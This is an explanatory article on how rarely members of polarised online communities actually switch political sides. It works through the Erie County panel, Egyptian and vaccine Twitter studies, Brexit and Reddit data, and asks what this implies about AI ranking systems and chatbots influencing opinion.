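# How often people switch sides in polarised online communities, and what this predicts about AI influence on political opinion

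## What counts as switching sides

Researchers can track opposing political camps on social media by counting who posts what. The balance of posts often shifts a good deal, but this does not necessarily mean that people have changed sides. During the Egyptian crisis of 2013, posts on Twitter went from mostly supporting military intervention to mostly opposing it, yet *Content and Network Dynamics Behind Egyptian Political Polarization on Twitter* (Borge-Holthoefer, Magdy and colleagues, 2015) found that fewer than 5% of the users examined changed sides.

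The balance of a debate can flip from one camp to the other without anyone changing their mind, if some people go quiet and others speak up. This matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) chooses much of what people read online and can also argue with them directly. If balances usually shift this way, an AI system could transform a public debate while persuading almost nobody. It's also possible that people rarely switch because their fellow users argue badly, in which case an AI that argues better might persuade more of them. Assessing either possibility requires first defining a switch.

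### Four things that can change separately

A person's stance is the side they take on a stated question, judged by their posts or answers. Their private belief is what they think, whether or not they say it. Party identity is the party they regard as their own, and vote choice is how they vote in a particular election. These four usually match, but not always.

Suppose a lifelong supporter of a conservative party posts in favour of a new motorway near her town. Her neighbours hate the plan, and after a few unpleasant exchanges she starts posting against it. Her stance has changed, but she still believes the town needs the road and wants the quarrel to stop. She still calls herself a conservative, and in the spring she votes for the party's candidate, who supports the motorway. A researcher who reads her posts will conclude that she switched sides, while one who asks about her vote will conclude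 that she didn't. If she had instead stopped posting and slowly decided that the neighbours were right, her posts would show no switch.

Switching, or conversion, means moving from one side of a question to the other. Reinforcement means holding the same side more firmly. The difference is easy to miss when researchers measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 with the dividing line at 50. Someone who drops from 90 to 60 has not switched, despite the large change, but someone who drops from 52 to 48 has.

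The remaining three terms describe changes in who takes part. Mobilisation is when people who already lean one way start to speak, vote or act. Withdrawal is when people fall silent or leave without taking the other side. Turnover is the change in a community's make-up as some people arrive and others leave.

### The Erie County panel

Social scientists were drawing these distinctions long before the internet. *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2025), the Greek edition of *The People's Choice*, describes how a team studied voters in Erie County, Ohio, from May to November 1940, as they chose between President Franklin Roosevelt and his Republican challenger, Wendell Willkie. Every month the team interviewed the same group of 600 or so people, known as a panel. A panel shows which individuals changed their position, whereas ordinary polls question new people each time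 and yield only totals. Monthly interviews might themselves have changed how people voted, so the team also kept three comparison groups of 600 and re-interviewed each only once during the campaign. According to Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, these groups' answers differed little from the panel's.

The last two interviews, in October and just after the election, show how much a stable total can hide. In October 42% of those who named a party meant to vote Democratic, and in November 41% of those who voted did so. Two separate polls would have suggested that almost nothing had happened. In fact 65 of the 483 people in the comparison, or 13%, departed in some way from what they had said in October. Only 11 of them crossed from one party to the other. Another 26 had named a party and then stayed at home, 22 had been undecided or had planned not to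 vote and then voted, and six were undecided and never voted. (Lazarsfeld and colleagues call all such changed answers "turnover", a wider sense of the word than arrivals and departures.)

Six of the late voters had told interviewers in October that they would not vote. All six voted Republican, and all said that a Republican campaign worker had visited them at the last moment and talked them into it. If they already leaned Republican, as seems likely, the visits only mobilised them, though six people is a very small sample.

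To measure change over the whole campaign, Lazarsfeld and colleagues compared each person's voting intention in May with their intention in October. They also predicted each person's party from social and economic standing, religion, and whether the person lived in town or country. When an undecided person settled on the predicted party, they called it activation, because they thought the campaign had brought out an existing leaning.

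| Change between May and October 1940 | Name in the study | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same party | Reinforcement | 53% |
| Undecided, then chose the predicted party | Activation | 14% |
| Undecided, then chose the other party | Conversion | 6% |
| Left the predicted party for the other one | Conversion | 2% |
| Left the other party for the predicted one | Reconversion | 3% |
| Named a party, then became undecided | Partial conversion | 6% |
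| Undecided both times | No effect | 16% |

The study's summary figure for conversion is 8%, but six of those eight points are people who had no side in May. Only 5% of the panel (the 2% and the 3%) moved from one party to the other. Lazarsfeld and colleagues treated the 53% as an upper limit, since many steady voters may have needed no reinforcing. They also thought 8% was probably too high, because three facts about a person only roughly predict that person's leanings. That problem doesn't affect the 5%, who changed parties whatever their background predicted.

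A comparison of two dates also misses anyone who left their side and came back in between. In a separate count that followed voters until they cast their ballots, 28% began undecided and later chose a party, 15% left their first choice and returned to it, and 8% changed party and stayed changed. This 8% is a different measure from the 8% for conversion, though Lowery and De Fleur treat the two as one figure. Some of those who returned had switched to the other party first, and if they are included, 12% of voters were on both sides at some point. The rate of switching in Erie County was therefore about 2%, 5%, 8% or 12%, depending on the interval, on whether the base is the whole panel or only those who voted, and on whether people who switched and then returned are counted. Any single figure for an online community depends on the same choices.

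Among people who moved from supporting a party to being undecided, 82% returned to it, compared with only 32% of those who moved to the other party. Indecision was therefore a poor sign that someone would switch, which is a good reason to count people who go silent online separately from those who change sides. The people who switched were, on the whole, the least interested in the election. Studies of frequent posters look only at keen participants, so they may miss the people most likely to switch.

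Erie County was one small place in one election, before television. *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2023) used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, each of which questioned the same people before and after the vote. In these surveys, between 17% and 29% of voters made up their minds in the final two months. Making up one's mind is a wider category than changing sides, so these figures don't measure how many voters switched.

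### Accounting for a change in the balance

A camp's share of posts can change a lot even when nobody switches sides. Suppose camp A has 60 users and camp B has 40. Everyone posts ten times in a month, so A writes 600 of the 1,000 posts, or 60%. The next month, A's users become discouraged and post five times each, while B's users post 15 times each. A now writes 300 of 900 posts, or 33%, although nobody has switched, joined or left. The drop in A's posting alone would have reduced its share to 43%, and the rise in B's posting alone would have reduced it to 50%.

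Quite different events could have produced the same 33%:

| What happens | Users in A | Users in B | Posts per user | A's share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 10 in both camps | 60% |
| A goes quiet and B grows louder | 60 | 40 | 5 in A, 15 in B | 33% |
| 27 of A's users switch to B | 33 | 67 | 10 in both camps | 33% |
| 80 new users join B | 60 | 120 | 10 in both camps | 33% |
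| 40 of A's users leave | 20 | 40 | 10 in both camps | 33% |

Almost half of camp A has changed sides in the third row, while nobody has in the other rows. Telling these cases apart requires data on individuals, which is also why the Erie County study used a panel.

The general rule is a piece of bookkeeping. Between any two dates, the change in the number of posts from camp A equals:

- the change in posting by people who stay in A,
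- plus the posts of new arrivals, minus the posts that departed members used to write,
- plus the posts of people who switch into A, minus the posts that people who switch out used to write for it.

B's total is calculated the same way, and A's share follows from the two totals. The rule holds by definition, so it can't explain why anyone fell silent or switched. It only makes sure that a researcher looks for every possible source of the change before crediting one of them.

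A similar rule applies in elections. *Not by turnout alone* (Hill, Hopkins and Huber, 2021) points out that a loyal supporter who votes in only one of two elections changes the margin between the parties by one vote. A voter who changes party changes the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one, so switching can matter even when it is rare.

Recent American figures bear this out. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, uses the word "defectors" for people who switch parties between elections and "drop-off voters" for those who vote in one election and skip the next. In Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump’s Victory in 2024*, 5% of Joe Biden's 2020 voters switched to Donald Trump and 15% did not vote. Of Trump's 2020 voters, 3% switched to Kamala Harris and 11% did not vote. Drop-off was roughly three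 times as common as switching on both sides. But what moves a margin is the difference between the two sides' losses, and each switcher counts twice. Applying these percentages to the 2020 result gives Trump a gain of about 2.3 points from switching and about 2.5 points from drop-off, which is close to a tie. (The percentages are rounded, so the sum is rough, and it leaves out new and returning voters, among whom Trump also did somewhat better.)

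Hill and colleagues estimated that voters switching the party they voted for did more than changes in who voted to shift the presidential result between 2012 and 2016 in Florida, Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania. In Nevada and Georgia, changes in who voted did more. The estimates draw on precinct results and the turnout records of 37 million registered voters across the six states. In the average Florida precinct, the Republican margin improved by 37 votes, while the Republicans' advantage in registered supporters who turned out improved by only 12. Because ballots are secret, Hill and colleagues had to infer switching from precinct totals, and some of the gap may come from voters registered with neither party. But they also counted a voter who moved house as two different people, which exaggerates the effect of changes in who voted.

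This is a strong reason not to assume that a change in the balance always comes from who turned up. It doesn't apply directly to social media, though. A user can post five hundred times, whereas a voter has only one vote, so changes in activity can outweigh other causes far more easily online.

### Networks, units and two kinds of AI

Studies of online camps usually start with a network, a map of who follows or reposts whom. Homophily is the tendency for connected people to be more alike than they would be by chance. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views they already share. Homophily does not guarantee an echo chamber, because someone whose friends all agree with them may still meet many opponents in the comments under a news story.

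The experiments often report effects in percentage points (pp) or standard deviations (SD). Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so camp A's fall from 60% to 33% is 27 pp. Researchers also use them for movement on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and researchers can use it to compare studies that used different scales. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a shift of 2.5 points.

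AI enters political discussion in two main ways. One is through ranking systems, which determine which posts, nearly always written by other people, reach the top of a user's feed. These systems can change the balance of views a user sees without changing the balance of what people write. For example, camp A might write 60% of the posts but fill only a third of the feed. If A's users then conclude that they are outnumbered and stop posting, the balance of what people write will change too, even though nobody has switched sides.

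Other systems, such as chatbots, compose their own arguments and can answer a person's objections as they come up, much as the Republican campaign workers could when they visited voters at home in Erie County. Those visits late in the campaign brought six people out to vote, but nothing in the interviews suggests that any of the six had changed their minds about Roosevelt.

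## How often users are seen to change sides

Researchers count switchers online by labelling each user at two or more dates and checking whose label has changed. The result depends on the interval and on who is counted, as in Erie County, but also on how researchers assign the labels. Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues published enough detail about their Egyptian data for a reader to check how much these choices matter.

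### Egypt in the summer of 2013

Egyptians held mass protests on 30 June 2013 against President Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and on 3 July the army under General Sisi overthrew him. His supporters held sit-ins until 14 August, when security forces broke them up and killed hundreds of people. Some observers thought the killings had turned the army's supporters against it, and Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues wanted to see whether this had happened on Twitter.

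They gathered 5.9 million Arabic tweets about Egyptian politics from 21 June to 30 September. Two Egyptians labelled 1,000 tweets as supporting the military intervention, opposing it or neutral. They then used these labels to train a text classifier to sort the rest. It matched the human labels on 87% of the tweets held back for testing.

For every user with at least five tweets that the program had assigned to a side, the team then compared the first third of that user's tweets with the last third. Users whose average stance had changed sides counted as switchers. Of 21,312 users, 970 went from supporting the intervention to opposing it, and 280 went the other way.

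Those two groups add up to 5.9% of users, although Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues put switching below 5%. They may have meant each direction separately, since the larger group is 4.6% of users. The rate fell when they counted only people with at least 10, 15 or 20 classified tweets, which they took as a sign that some apparent switches among less active users were classifier mistakes.

The method also misses some people who may have changed their minds. It divides each user's own tweets into thirds, rather than dividing the summer into thirds. Someone who posted 20 tweets in June and then fell silent therefore counts as stable, even though she posted nothing after the events that might have changed her mind. The 21,312 users are also only about 2% of the million or so accounts in the collection, because the rest had too few classified tweets to compare.

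### How many false switches the classifier could create

The program is wrong 13% of the time, so it will sometimes make a user who never changed sides look like a switcher. We can estimate how often from the team's table of errors. In testing, the program classified 11.9% of supporting tweets as opposing and 6.4% as neutral. It classified 5.4% of opposing tweets as supporting and 2.2% as neutral. Tweets classified as neutral are left out of the comparison. Among the rest, the program reversed 12.7% of supporters' tweets (11.9 out of 93.6) and 5.5% of opponents' tweets (5.4 out of 97.8).

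If a supporter never changes sides and has one classified tweet at each end of the summer, she will still look like a switcher if the program misclassifies exactly one of the two. If the program's errors are independent, the chance of this is 2 × 0.127 × 0.873, or 22%. For an opponent who never changes sides, it is 2 × 0.055 × 0.945, or 10%. The risk falls quickly with more tweets, because the program has to misclassify most of the tweets at one end.

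| Classified tweets at each end | Steady supporters who look like switchers | Steady opponents who look like switchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 10% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.3% |

A user with the minimum of five classified tweets has only one or two in each third. If all 21,312 users had one at each end and none of them ever changed their mind, independent errors would still produce somewhere between 2,200 and 4,700 apparent switchers, depending on the mix of supporters and opponents. The study found 1,250. So the total, taken alone, is no evidence that anybody switched. (It is lower than the calculation predicts partly because many users had more tweets. The errors are probably not independent either. A program that misses someone's sarcasm in June will probably miss it in September too, and a person misread the same way twice looks stable.)

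The direction of the switches is more useful, because false switches should split evenly between the two directions, but the observed switches were 970 against 280. Our steady supporter has a 0.873 × 0.127 chance of a correct reading followed by a wrong one, and the same chance of the reverse. This is also true of steady opponents, and of people with more tweets, as long as the error rate stays constant over the summer.

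If equal numbers of users were wrongly counted as switching in each direction, that number was at most 280. On that assumption, constant errors can't explain the net movement of 690 users, or 3.2%, and the number of real switchers is between 690 and 1,250. Errors also hide some real switches. With one tweet at each end, they would shrink the net flow by about 18%, so an observed net flow of 690 could mean a true one of about 840.

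All of this rests on the fragile assumption that the error rate is constant. Suppose the program misclassifies steady opponents at a rate of e₁ early in the summer and e₂ late in the summer. The false flow towards opposition is e₁(1 − e₂) and the false flow away from it is e₂(1 − e₁), so the net false flow towards opposition is e₁ − e₂. If half the sample were steady opponents with one tweet at each end, an error rate 6.5 points higher in June than in September would produce the whole net movement of 3.2%. With more tweets per person, the error rate would have to change by more.

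There are good reasons to suspect such a change. The program learned partly from hashtags, and many of the hashtags that marked opposition referred to events that had not yet happened in June, such as the coup and the killings at the Rabia sit-in. Opponents were therefore probably harder to recognise before the coup, which would create false switches towards opposition, the same direction as the net movement. Nobody measured the program's accuracy month by month, and the overall figure of 87% is probably too high because the 1,000 test tweets came from the 12% of the collection that contained tell-tale words or hashtags.

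A separate problem is that Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues treated opposition to Morsi as support for military intervention. On 21 June, one of their example switchers called for a march to oust Morsi, and on 19 July the same user promoted a march against the coup. These positions are compatible, since a person could want Morsi to go without wanting the army to remove him. The team's own analysis found that his secular opponents were divided about the army. Some of the 690 switchers may therefore have kept the same opinions as the dispute moved from Morsi's presidency to the coup.

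The evidence for real conversion in Egypt is therefore weaker than the lopsided flows suggest. The evidence that few users visibly switch is stronger, since even the raw count, which includes false positives, is only 5.9%.

### Moving between retweet communities

Researchers can also label people by whom they retweet, which avoids interpreting their words. Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues did this for the older divide between secular and Islamist Egyptians. An algorithm spread labels from accounts of known allegiance, so that users generally took the label of the people they retweeted. The researchers built a new network for each day and checked who had changed label since the day before. Usually about 3% had, in roughly equal numbers each way. On 3 July, 8% had, and 90% of them went from secular to Islamist.

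A daily rate of 3% adds up quickly if the changes last. If a random 3% of users changed label each day, a user's label in June would be no guide to their label at the end of September. The tweets show far less movement than that, although they concern a slightly different question. Most of the daily changes probably came from the same loosely attached users switching back and forth. The true amount of this switching may have been higher than measured, because each network covered three days and shared two of them with the next, and the algorithm started each day from the previous day's labels.

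Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues suggest that the peak on 3 July may reflect a temporary shift of attention. The labels depended largely on two accounts, Morsi's own and that of the secular politician Mohamed ElBaradei. The army overthrew Morsi that day, so many people who disliked him had reason to pass on news from his side.

Rates are similar in American data. Albanese, Feuerstein and Balenzuela (2024), in *Polarization Dynamics*, mapped retweets among users who mentioned Donald Trump in one week of May 2020 and one week of June. An algorithm divided each week's network into two communities, one containing Trump's account and the other Joe Biden's. Between 5% and 8% of each community's members had moved to the other a month later.

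Users who changed sides had made an average of 1.9 retweets by the study's measure, compared with 6.2 for those who stayed, and other users had seldom retweeted them. Albanese and colleagues suggest that people leave when they feel little affinity with a community and get no response from it. But the algorithm can also easily misclassify someone with only two retweets, because a single new retweet can change which community it assigns them to.

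Albanese and colleagues scored the emotional tone of tweets about Trump from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) to see whether people who switched communities had changed their views. People who moved from the Republican community to the Democratic one became more negative by 0.066, while those who stayed in the Republican community became more positive by 0.035. This is consistent with a very small change in opinion. But people who moved the other way also became more negative, by 0.036, when they would be expected to become more positive if they had come to support Trump. Many of these people probably changed whom they retweeted without changing their views much.

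Achitouv and Chavalarias (2026), in *D-MODD*, place users on a continuous line instead of in two boxes. They used the retweets of 691,993 Twitter users who discussed climate change in 2022 to give each a position every week, with accounts known to favour climate action centred at +2 and accounts known to deny the problem at −2. They then fitted an equation to the weekly movements:

dx = F(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW

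Here x is a user's position, F is the average pull on someone at that position, D sets the size of the random movements there, and dW is the random element. The fitted pull changes direction around zero, drawing users towards the nearer camp. Random movements are smallest near the camps and largest between them. A user who strays a little from their camp will therefore usually drift back, while one who reaches the middle could end up on either side.

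The equation explains why switching might be rare, but Achitouv and Chavalarias don't report how many people crossed zero. Some of the apparent pull back to camp may also come from measurement error. If a user's true position never moves but each week's measurement is slightly off, an unusually high reading will tend to be followed by a lower one, and the user will seem to return to camp without having left. Each position was also based on three weeks of retweets, so consecutive readings shared two weeks of data and were bound to be similar.

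### People who stay for months or years

A month or a summer may be too short for people to change their minds. Longer studies can follow only those who keep posting, often a small minority. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), for instance, over 70% of active users of a Brexit forum appeared in only one of 27 periods.

Changing sides is more common over four years, but still unusual. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) covers 6,786 Twitter users who posted at least ten times in both 2020 and 2024. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 3.8% had moved to the right by 2024, while 12.6% of those who leaned right had moved to the left. A score of zero separated the two sides, so people who began close to it could cross with a very small change.

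*Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) scored 194,340 American users on the news outlets they shared in each of six successive quarters. The "right-leaning" group shrank from 14.9% to 9.5% of these users, while the more firmly "right" group grew from 11.2% to 16.2%. Their combined share barely changed, going from 26.2% to 25.7%. Most of the movement was between neighbouring categories, so the growth on the right looks much more like people moving further along their own side than people switching sides. The centre also shrank, from 12.2% to 7.6%, but moving from the centre to one side is not changing sides.

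*Political Partisanship and Anti-Science Attitudes in Online Discussions about Covid-19* (2020) examined tweets from seven roughly fortnightly periods early in the pandemic. About 3,000 users tweeted in all seven periods, and their political and scientific leanings barely changed, even as the mix of people tweeting did. In a similar pattern on Reddit, new users contributed disproportionately to a sharp rise in polarisation in 2016, according to *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2020).

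Like the most interested voters in Erie County, people who post steadily for years are probably less likely than most to change sides, so these figures are a poor guide to how often casual users do.

### Vaccines: 2.5% or 22%

The pandemic seems a promising time to look for people changing their minds, because the vaccines were new, the evidence about them kept developing, and everyone had to decide whether to get vaccinated. Two studies of vaccine tweets from overlapping periods report very different figures for how often users changed sides.

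*Winds of Change* (Poddar, Mondal and colleagues, 2021) used a strict standard for labelling users. A user counted as pro- or anti-vaccine in a given period only if they had posted at least three tweets on vaccines and more than 70% of those tweets took that side. Of the 9,883 users who could be labelled in both 2018–19 and 2020, 239 (2.4%) changed sides. Of the 18,203 who could be labelled in both 2020 and the first three months of 2021, 450 (2.5%) did.

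The main direction of switching reversed once vaccination began. In 2020, 218 of the 239 switchers turned against vaccines. In early 2021, 329 of the 450 switchers turned in favour, which was 4% of those who had been opposed. One user who had earlier warned that vaccine safety was unproven wrote in 2020 that her husband had died after catching the virus, and that she planned to get the vaccine as soon as she could.

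Unlike the Egyptian team, Poddar and colleagues checked their labels separately for each period. Human readers agreed with 291 of 300 labels (97%), including all 100 from 2018–19. In the 2021 sample, however, six of the 50 people labelled as vaccine opponents were really supporters, because the program had mistaken complaints about badly run vaccination programmes for hostility to vaccines. The same kind of drift could have distorted the Egyptian figures. Here it would create false switches against vaccines and hide real ones in favour. Many of the 121 people who seemed to turn against vaccines in 2021 may therefore have been mislabelled, but the larger movement in favour is probably real.

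In *To be a pro-vax or not, the COVID-19 vaccine conundrum on Twitter*, Zaidi, Ye and colleagues (2023) counted the users who posted at least one pro-vaccine tweet and at least one anti-vaccine tweet between March 2020 and March 2021. They found 1.9 million, or 22% of all users who took a side in any tweet. These users were unusually active and wrote 85% of the anti-vaccine tweets.

Classifier errors don't explain the difference. Zaidi and colleagues estimated the chance that each person had at least one correctly labelled tweet on each side. For someone with a single tweet of each kind, that chance was between 35% and 87%, depending on which of their accuracy figures applies, and it approached 100% for someone with many of each. Adding up these chances still gave an estimated 1.2 to 1.8 million people who had tweeted on both sides.

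The two studies define a change of side differently. A person who tweets in favour of vaccines 50 times and once shares a worrying story about side effects belongs to the 22%, but Poddar and colleagues would call her a steady supporter. They left out anyone with a more even mixture, and in total excluded 78% of the people who posted three or more vaccine tweets in 2020. Retweeting a post is also a weaker commitment than writing one, and retweets made up 67% of the tweets in which Zaidi and colleagues saw a user reverse position. Poddar and colleagues had no retweets in their data.

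The reversals seldom lasted. Many of the active users went back and forth repeatedly, especially after Pfizer announced its trial results in November 2020. Zaidi and colleagues say that nobody in their data opposed vaccines for a while and then made a lasting switch to supporting them. That is probably too strong, since 329 people in the other study did something close to it. Still, the great majority of the 22% seem to have been ambivalent throughout. Some later deleted anti-vaccine tweets. By early 2023, 28% of this group's anti-vaccine tweets had disappeared, compared with 20% of their pro-vaccine tweets, though Twitter may have removed some of them.

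### Brexit labels that changed within days

The highest figures come from the Brexit debate. Calisir and Brambilla (2019), in *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media*, compared users' tweets before and after the June 2016 referendum and concluded that 62% of Leave supporters and 33% of Remain supporters had changed their stance.

This is hard to take as a measure of conversion. The classifier scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and more than half the users in the collection had tweeted about Brexit only once, so many of the comparisons probably rested on very few tweets. Vocabulary also changed after the vote. The hashtags that identified Leave supporters were mostly campaign slogans such as "vote leave" and "take control", which people then had little reason to use, while the Remain list included "stop Brexit", which fitted the debate in the years that followed.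 Leave supporters would therefore have become harder to recognise after June 2016, and Remain supporters easier.

Even human readers can't always tell which side a user is on. Lai, Patti and colleagues (2020), in *#Brexit*, studied 600 users over three 24-hour windows, all within nine days around the referendum. British annotators read three tweets by each user from each window and labelled the user as Leave, Remain or "none", meaning they couldn't tell. The label changed at least once for 42% of users, but this includes changes to or from "none".

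Two-fifths of users changed label in about a week, but this overstates how many changed their minds about Europe. Many of the changes involved the "none" label, including 9.5% of users who went from Leave to "none", and "none" can mean that a user's three tweets were vague. Annotators also agreed with one another less in each successive window. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people may have changed how they wrote rather than what they believed. Leave voters, for example, no longer needed to tell anyone how to vote after the result.

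### Changing position during an argument

The studies described above all compare what people post at different times, regardless of what happened in between. Other studies examine single conversations in which one user replies directly to another.

Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *TruthStance*, collected discussions from Truth Social, a social network used mostly by Trump's supporters. They used a large language model to label whether each reply supported, opposed or was neutral towards the post or comment it answered. The model agreed with human labels 84% of the time. The researchers then followed these labels up the chain of replies to infer where each comment stood on the claim in the original post. Among people who replied at least five times in one discussion, those who began by supporting the claim often moved to neutral, while those who began by opposing it mostly kept opposing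 it. Few switched from one side to the other.

The drift to neutral probably happened because people changed the subject. Among direct replies to a post, 16% were neutral towards its claim, compared with 79% of replies six or more levels down, where people were often talking about something else. Supporters who turned neutral had stopped expressing a view on the original claim, which is closer to withdrawing than to changing sides.

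The results are very different on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, by Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, covers about 40,000 social and political posts over seven years. The poster awarded a delta in 18,843 of these discussions and did not in 21,005, so 47% ended in a declared change of view.

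That is roughly eight times the raw rate in Egypt, but a delta marks something much smaller than a change of sides, because forum members also award one for a partial change of view. Someone who thinks all drugs should be legal could award a delta after accepting an exception for fentanyl and still firmly favour legalisation. The posters also chose the topic and asked to be challenged. Posts received about 61 comments each on average, so a poster typically had many people trying to change their mind.

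Petruzzellis and colleagues tracked which political forums people commented in for a year before and after they posted on r/ChangeMyView. Those who reported a change of view were roughly 20% more likely to stop commenting in r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters. People who report a change of view may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the argument may not have caused them to leave. Still, r/ChangeMyView is good evidence that ordinary users can change one another's views when the listener wants to hear the other side, though most political exchanges online don't start with that invitation.

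### Asking the same people again

Every figure above depends on what people chose to post. Surveys that re-interview the same people avoid this because they also reach those who stopped posting or never posted.

Pew Research Center surveyed the same group of American adults repeatedly between December 2015 and March 2017, a period that included Trump's first election. Pew put the main result in the title of its 2017 report, *Partisan Identification Is "Sticky," but About 10% Switched Parties Over the Past Year*. These figures include people who only lean towards a party, who can switch easily. People seem to change their vote less often than their party label, since 3% to 5% of each side's 2020 voters had switched to the other side by 2024.

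A rate of 10% in little more than a year is higher than most of the Twitter figures. One likely reason is that surveys include less interested people, whom studies of steady posters leave out. Another is survey error. People misread questions or give whichever answer comes to mind that day, and researchers can't tell from only two interviews whether someone did this or really changed sides.

Interviewing the same people three times can help distinguish lasting changes of opinion from temporary variation in their answers. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey explain why in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). If people revise their opinions and keep the new ones, their third answer should resemble their second more than their first, because the second already includes some of the revisions. If their answers only vary around a settled disposition, the second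 is no more up to date than the first, and the two should predict the third equally well.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better overall. Most changes between interviews were temporary, much like the back-and-forth in the vaccine tweets. Some changes lasted, and these were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

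## What moves the balance of opinion when few people switch

When opinion in an online community shifts a lot but only a few per cent of members have changed sides, most of the shift probably came from people joining, leaving, or changing how much they post. Researchers have tried to measure these contributions on Reddit, on Twitter and in elections. Switching matters most in elections, where everyone has one vote. The Reddit studies seem to disagree, partly because they define a "new" user differently.

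### Placing Reddit's communities on a political scale

Reddit has many thousands of forums, called subreddits, each with its own topic. In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Isaac Waller and Ashton Anderson used 5.1 billion comments posted up to the end of 2018 to place the 10,006 largest subreddits on a scale from left to right. They looked only at which users commented in which subreddits, not at the text of the comments.

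The researchers first gave an algorithm a list of pairs, each made up of a user and a subreddit where that user had commented. The algorithm gave every subreddit a position in a 150-dimensional space, placing two subreddits close together if similar people commented in them.

Waller and Anderson then found the direction in this space that runs from left to right. They started with r/democrats and r/Conservative, which are similar apart from their politics, and calculated the difference between their positions. They searched for nine more pairs of similar subreddits that differed in nearly the same way, such as r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters, and averaged all ten differences. A subreddit scores further to the right the more its commenters resemble those of the ten right-leaning forums and the less they resemble those of the ten left-leaning ones. Scores are in standard deviations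 (SD) from the average subreddit.

In *Quantifying social media's social structure*, a plain-language account of the work, Waller and Anderson write that users "vote with their feet". The scores clearly separated 32 subreddits that described themselves as left-wing from 18 that described themselves as right-wing. They also correlated with how cities voted in 2016, though only at about 0.4. But the scale depends a good deal on which forums define it. When the researchers started from r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald instead, the new scores correlated with the old ones at just 0.55. They think this is because Trump's online supporters behaved differently from other Republicans.

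Each comment takes the score of the subreddit it appears in, so a Democrat's comments arguing with people in r/The_Donald count as far-right activity. If someone changes her mind about Trump but keeps commenting in the same forums, her comments are scored as before.

### New and existing users in 2016

Waller and Anderson measured polarisation as the average distance of comments in 553 political subreddits from the centre of the scale, in either direction. The average stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 SD from 2012 to the end of 2015, then rose to 1.86 SD in November 2016, when Trump won the presidency. The most extreme subreddits, more than 3 SD from the centre, had 2.8% of political comments in January 2015 and 24.8% in November 2016.

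Few individual users moved at least one standard deviation further from the centre within a year. Waller and Anderson compared the same users in months a year apart, leaving out anyone with fewer than ten political comments in either month. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of users had moved that far. The share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016.

These percentages measure movement towards the extremes, which is different from switching sides. A user who went from 2 SD left of centre to 2 SD right of centre would have switched sides but wouldn't count, because her distance from the centre would be the same. A conservative who left a mild conservative forum for r/The_Donald would count without having switched sides. So the 11.3% isn't comparable with the switching rates from Egypt or the vaccine debate, and the share of Reddit users who switched could be higher or lower.

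The researchers also divided each year's change in polarisation between new and existing users. If new users write a share n of this year's comments, then:

- new users' contribution = n × (new users' average this year − everyone's average last year)
- existing users' contribution = (1 − n) × (existing users' average this year − everyone's average last year)

The contributions of new and existing users always add up to the total change. Suppose last year's average was 1.2 SD. This year new users write 40% of the comments and average 2.0, while existing users write the other 60% and average 1.5. The overall average is 1.7, a rise of 0.5. New users contributed 0.4 × (2.0 − 1.2) = 0.32 of that rise, and existing users contributed 0.6 × (1.5 − 1.2) = 0.18.

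In 2016 new users wrote 38% of the political comments on Reddit. According to Waller and Anderson, polarisation rose 2.17 times as much as it would have if these newcomers had only matched the 2015 average. People who were already discussing politics on Reddit therefore account for 46% of the rise (1/2.17), and newcomers account for the other 54%, which is more than their share of the comments. Existing users from every earlier year became more polarised at the same time, and the most recent arrivals among them moved furthest.

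This division doesn't fully separate turnover from individual change. A user counts as new if their first comment in a political subreddit came less than 12 months earlier. Someone who had discussed cars on Reddit for five years and turned to politics in 2016 therefore counts as new, although she is a case of mobilisation. The average for existing users can also rise without any of them moving, if those in extreme subreddits comment more and those in moderate ones comment less.

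All of the rise was on the right. In right-leaning subreddits the average distance from the centre grew from 2.12 SD in November 2015 to 3.55 SD a year later, while on the left it fell from 1.60 to 1.57 and in the centre it hardly changed. This fits the rapid growth of r/The_Donald, which gave Trump's supporters a new place to gather. Some of the 11.3% may simply have followed other users there from other conservative forums. Reddit did little to personalise feeds in those years, so a shift this large can happen without a ranking system tailored to each user.

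### Who is left to study

Departures cause a different problem, because researchers can only measure change in people who keep posting. *Brexit Means Brexit* examines this on r/Brexit, a subreddit where people argued about Britain's exit from the European Union. The researchers divided 871,955 posts and comments from November 2015 to February 2021 into 27 periods, using major political events as the boundaries. Of the active users, 70.5% appeared in only one period, and fewer than 1% appeared in three or more in a row.

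With so few people staying, any study that follows users over time risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain. Heavy losses bias the result only if the people who leave are more or less likely to switch than the people who stay. Suppose a forum has 50 firm members and 50 waverers, and ten of the waverers change sides during the year, so the true rate of switching is 10%. If 40 waverers then leave, including eight of the ten who changed sides, a researcher will find two switchers among the remaining 60 people, or about 3%. But if half of each group leaves, including half of the switchers, the researcher will find five switchers among 50 people, which is the true rate of 10%.

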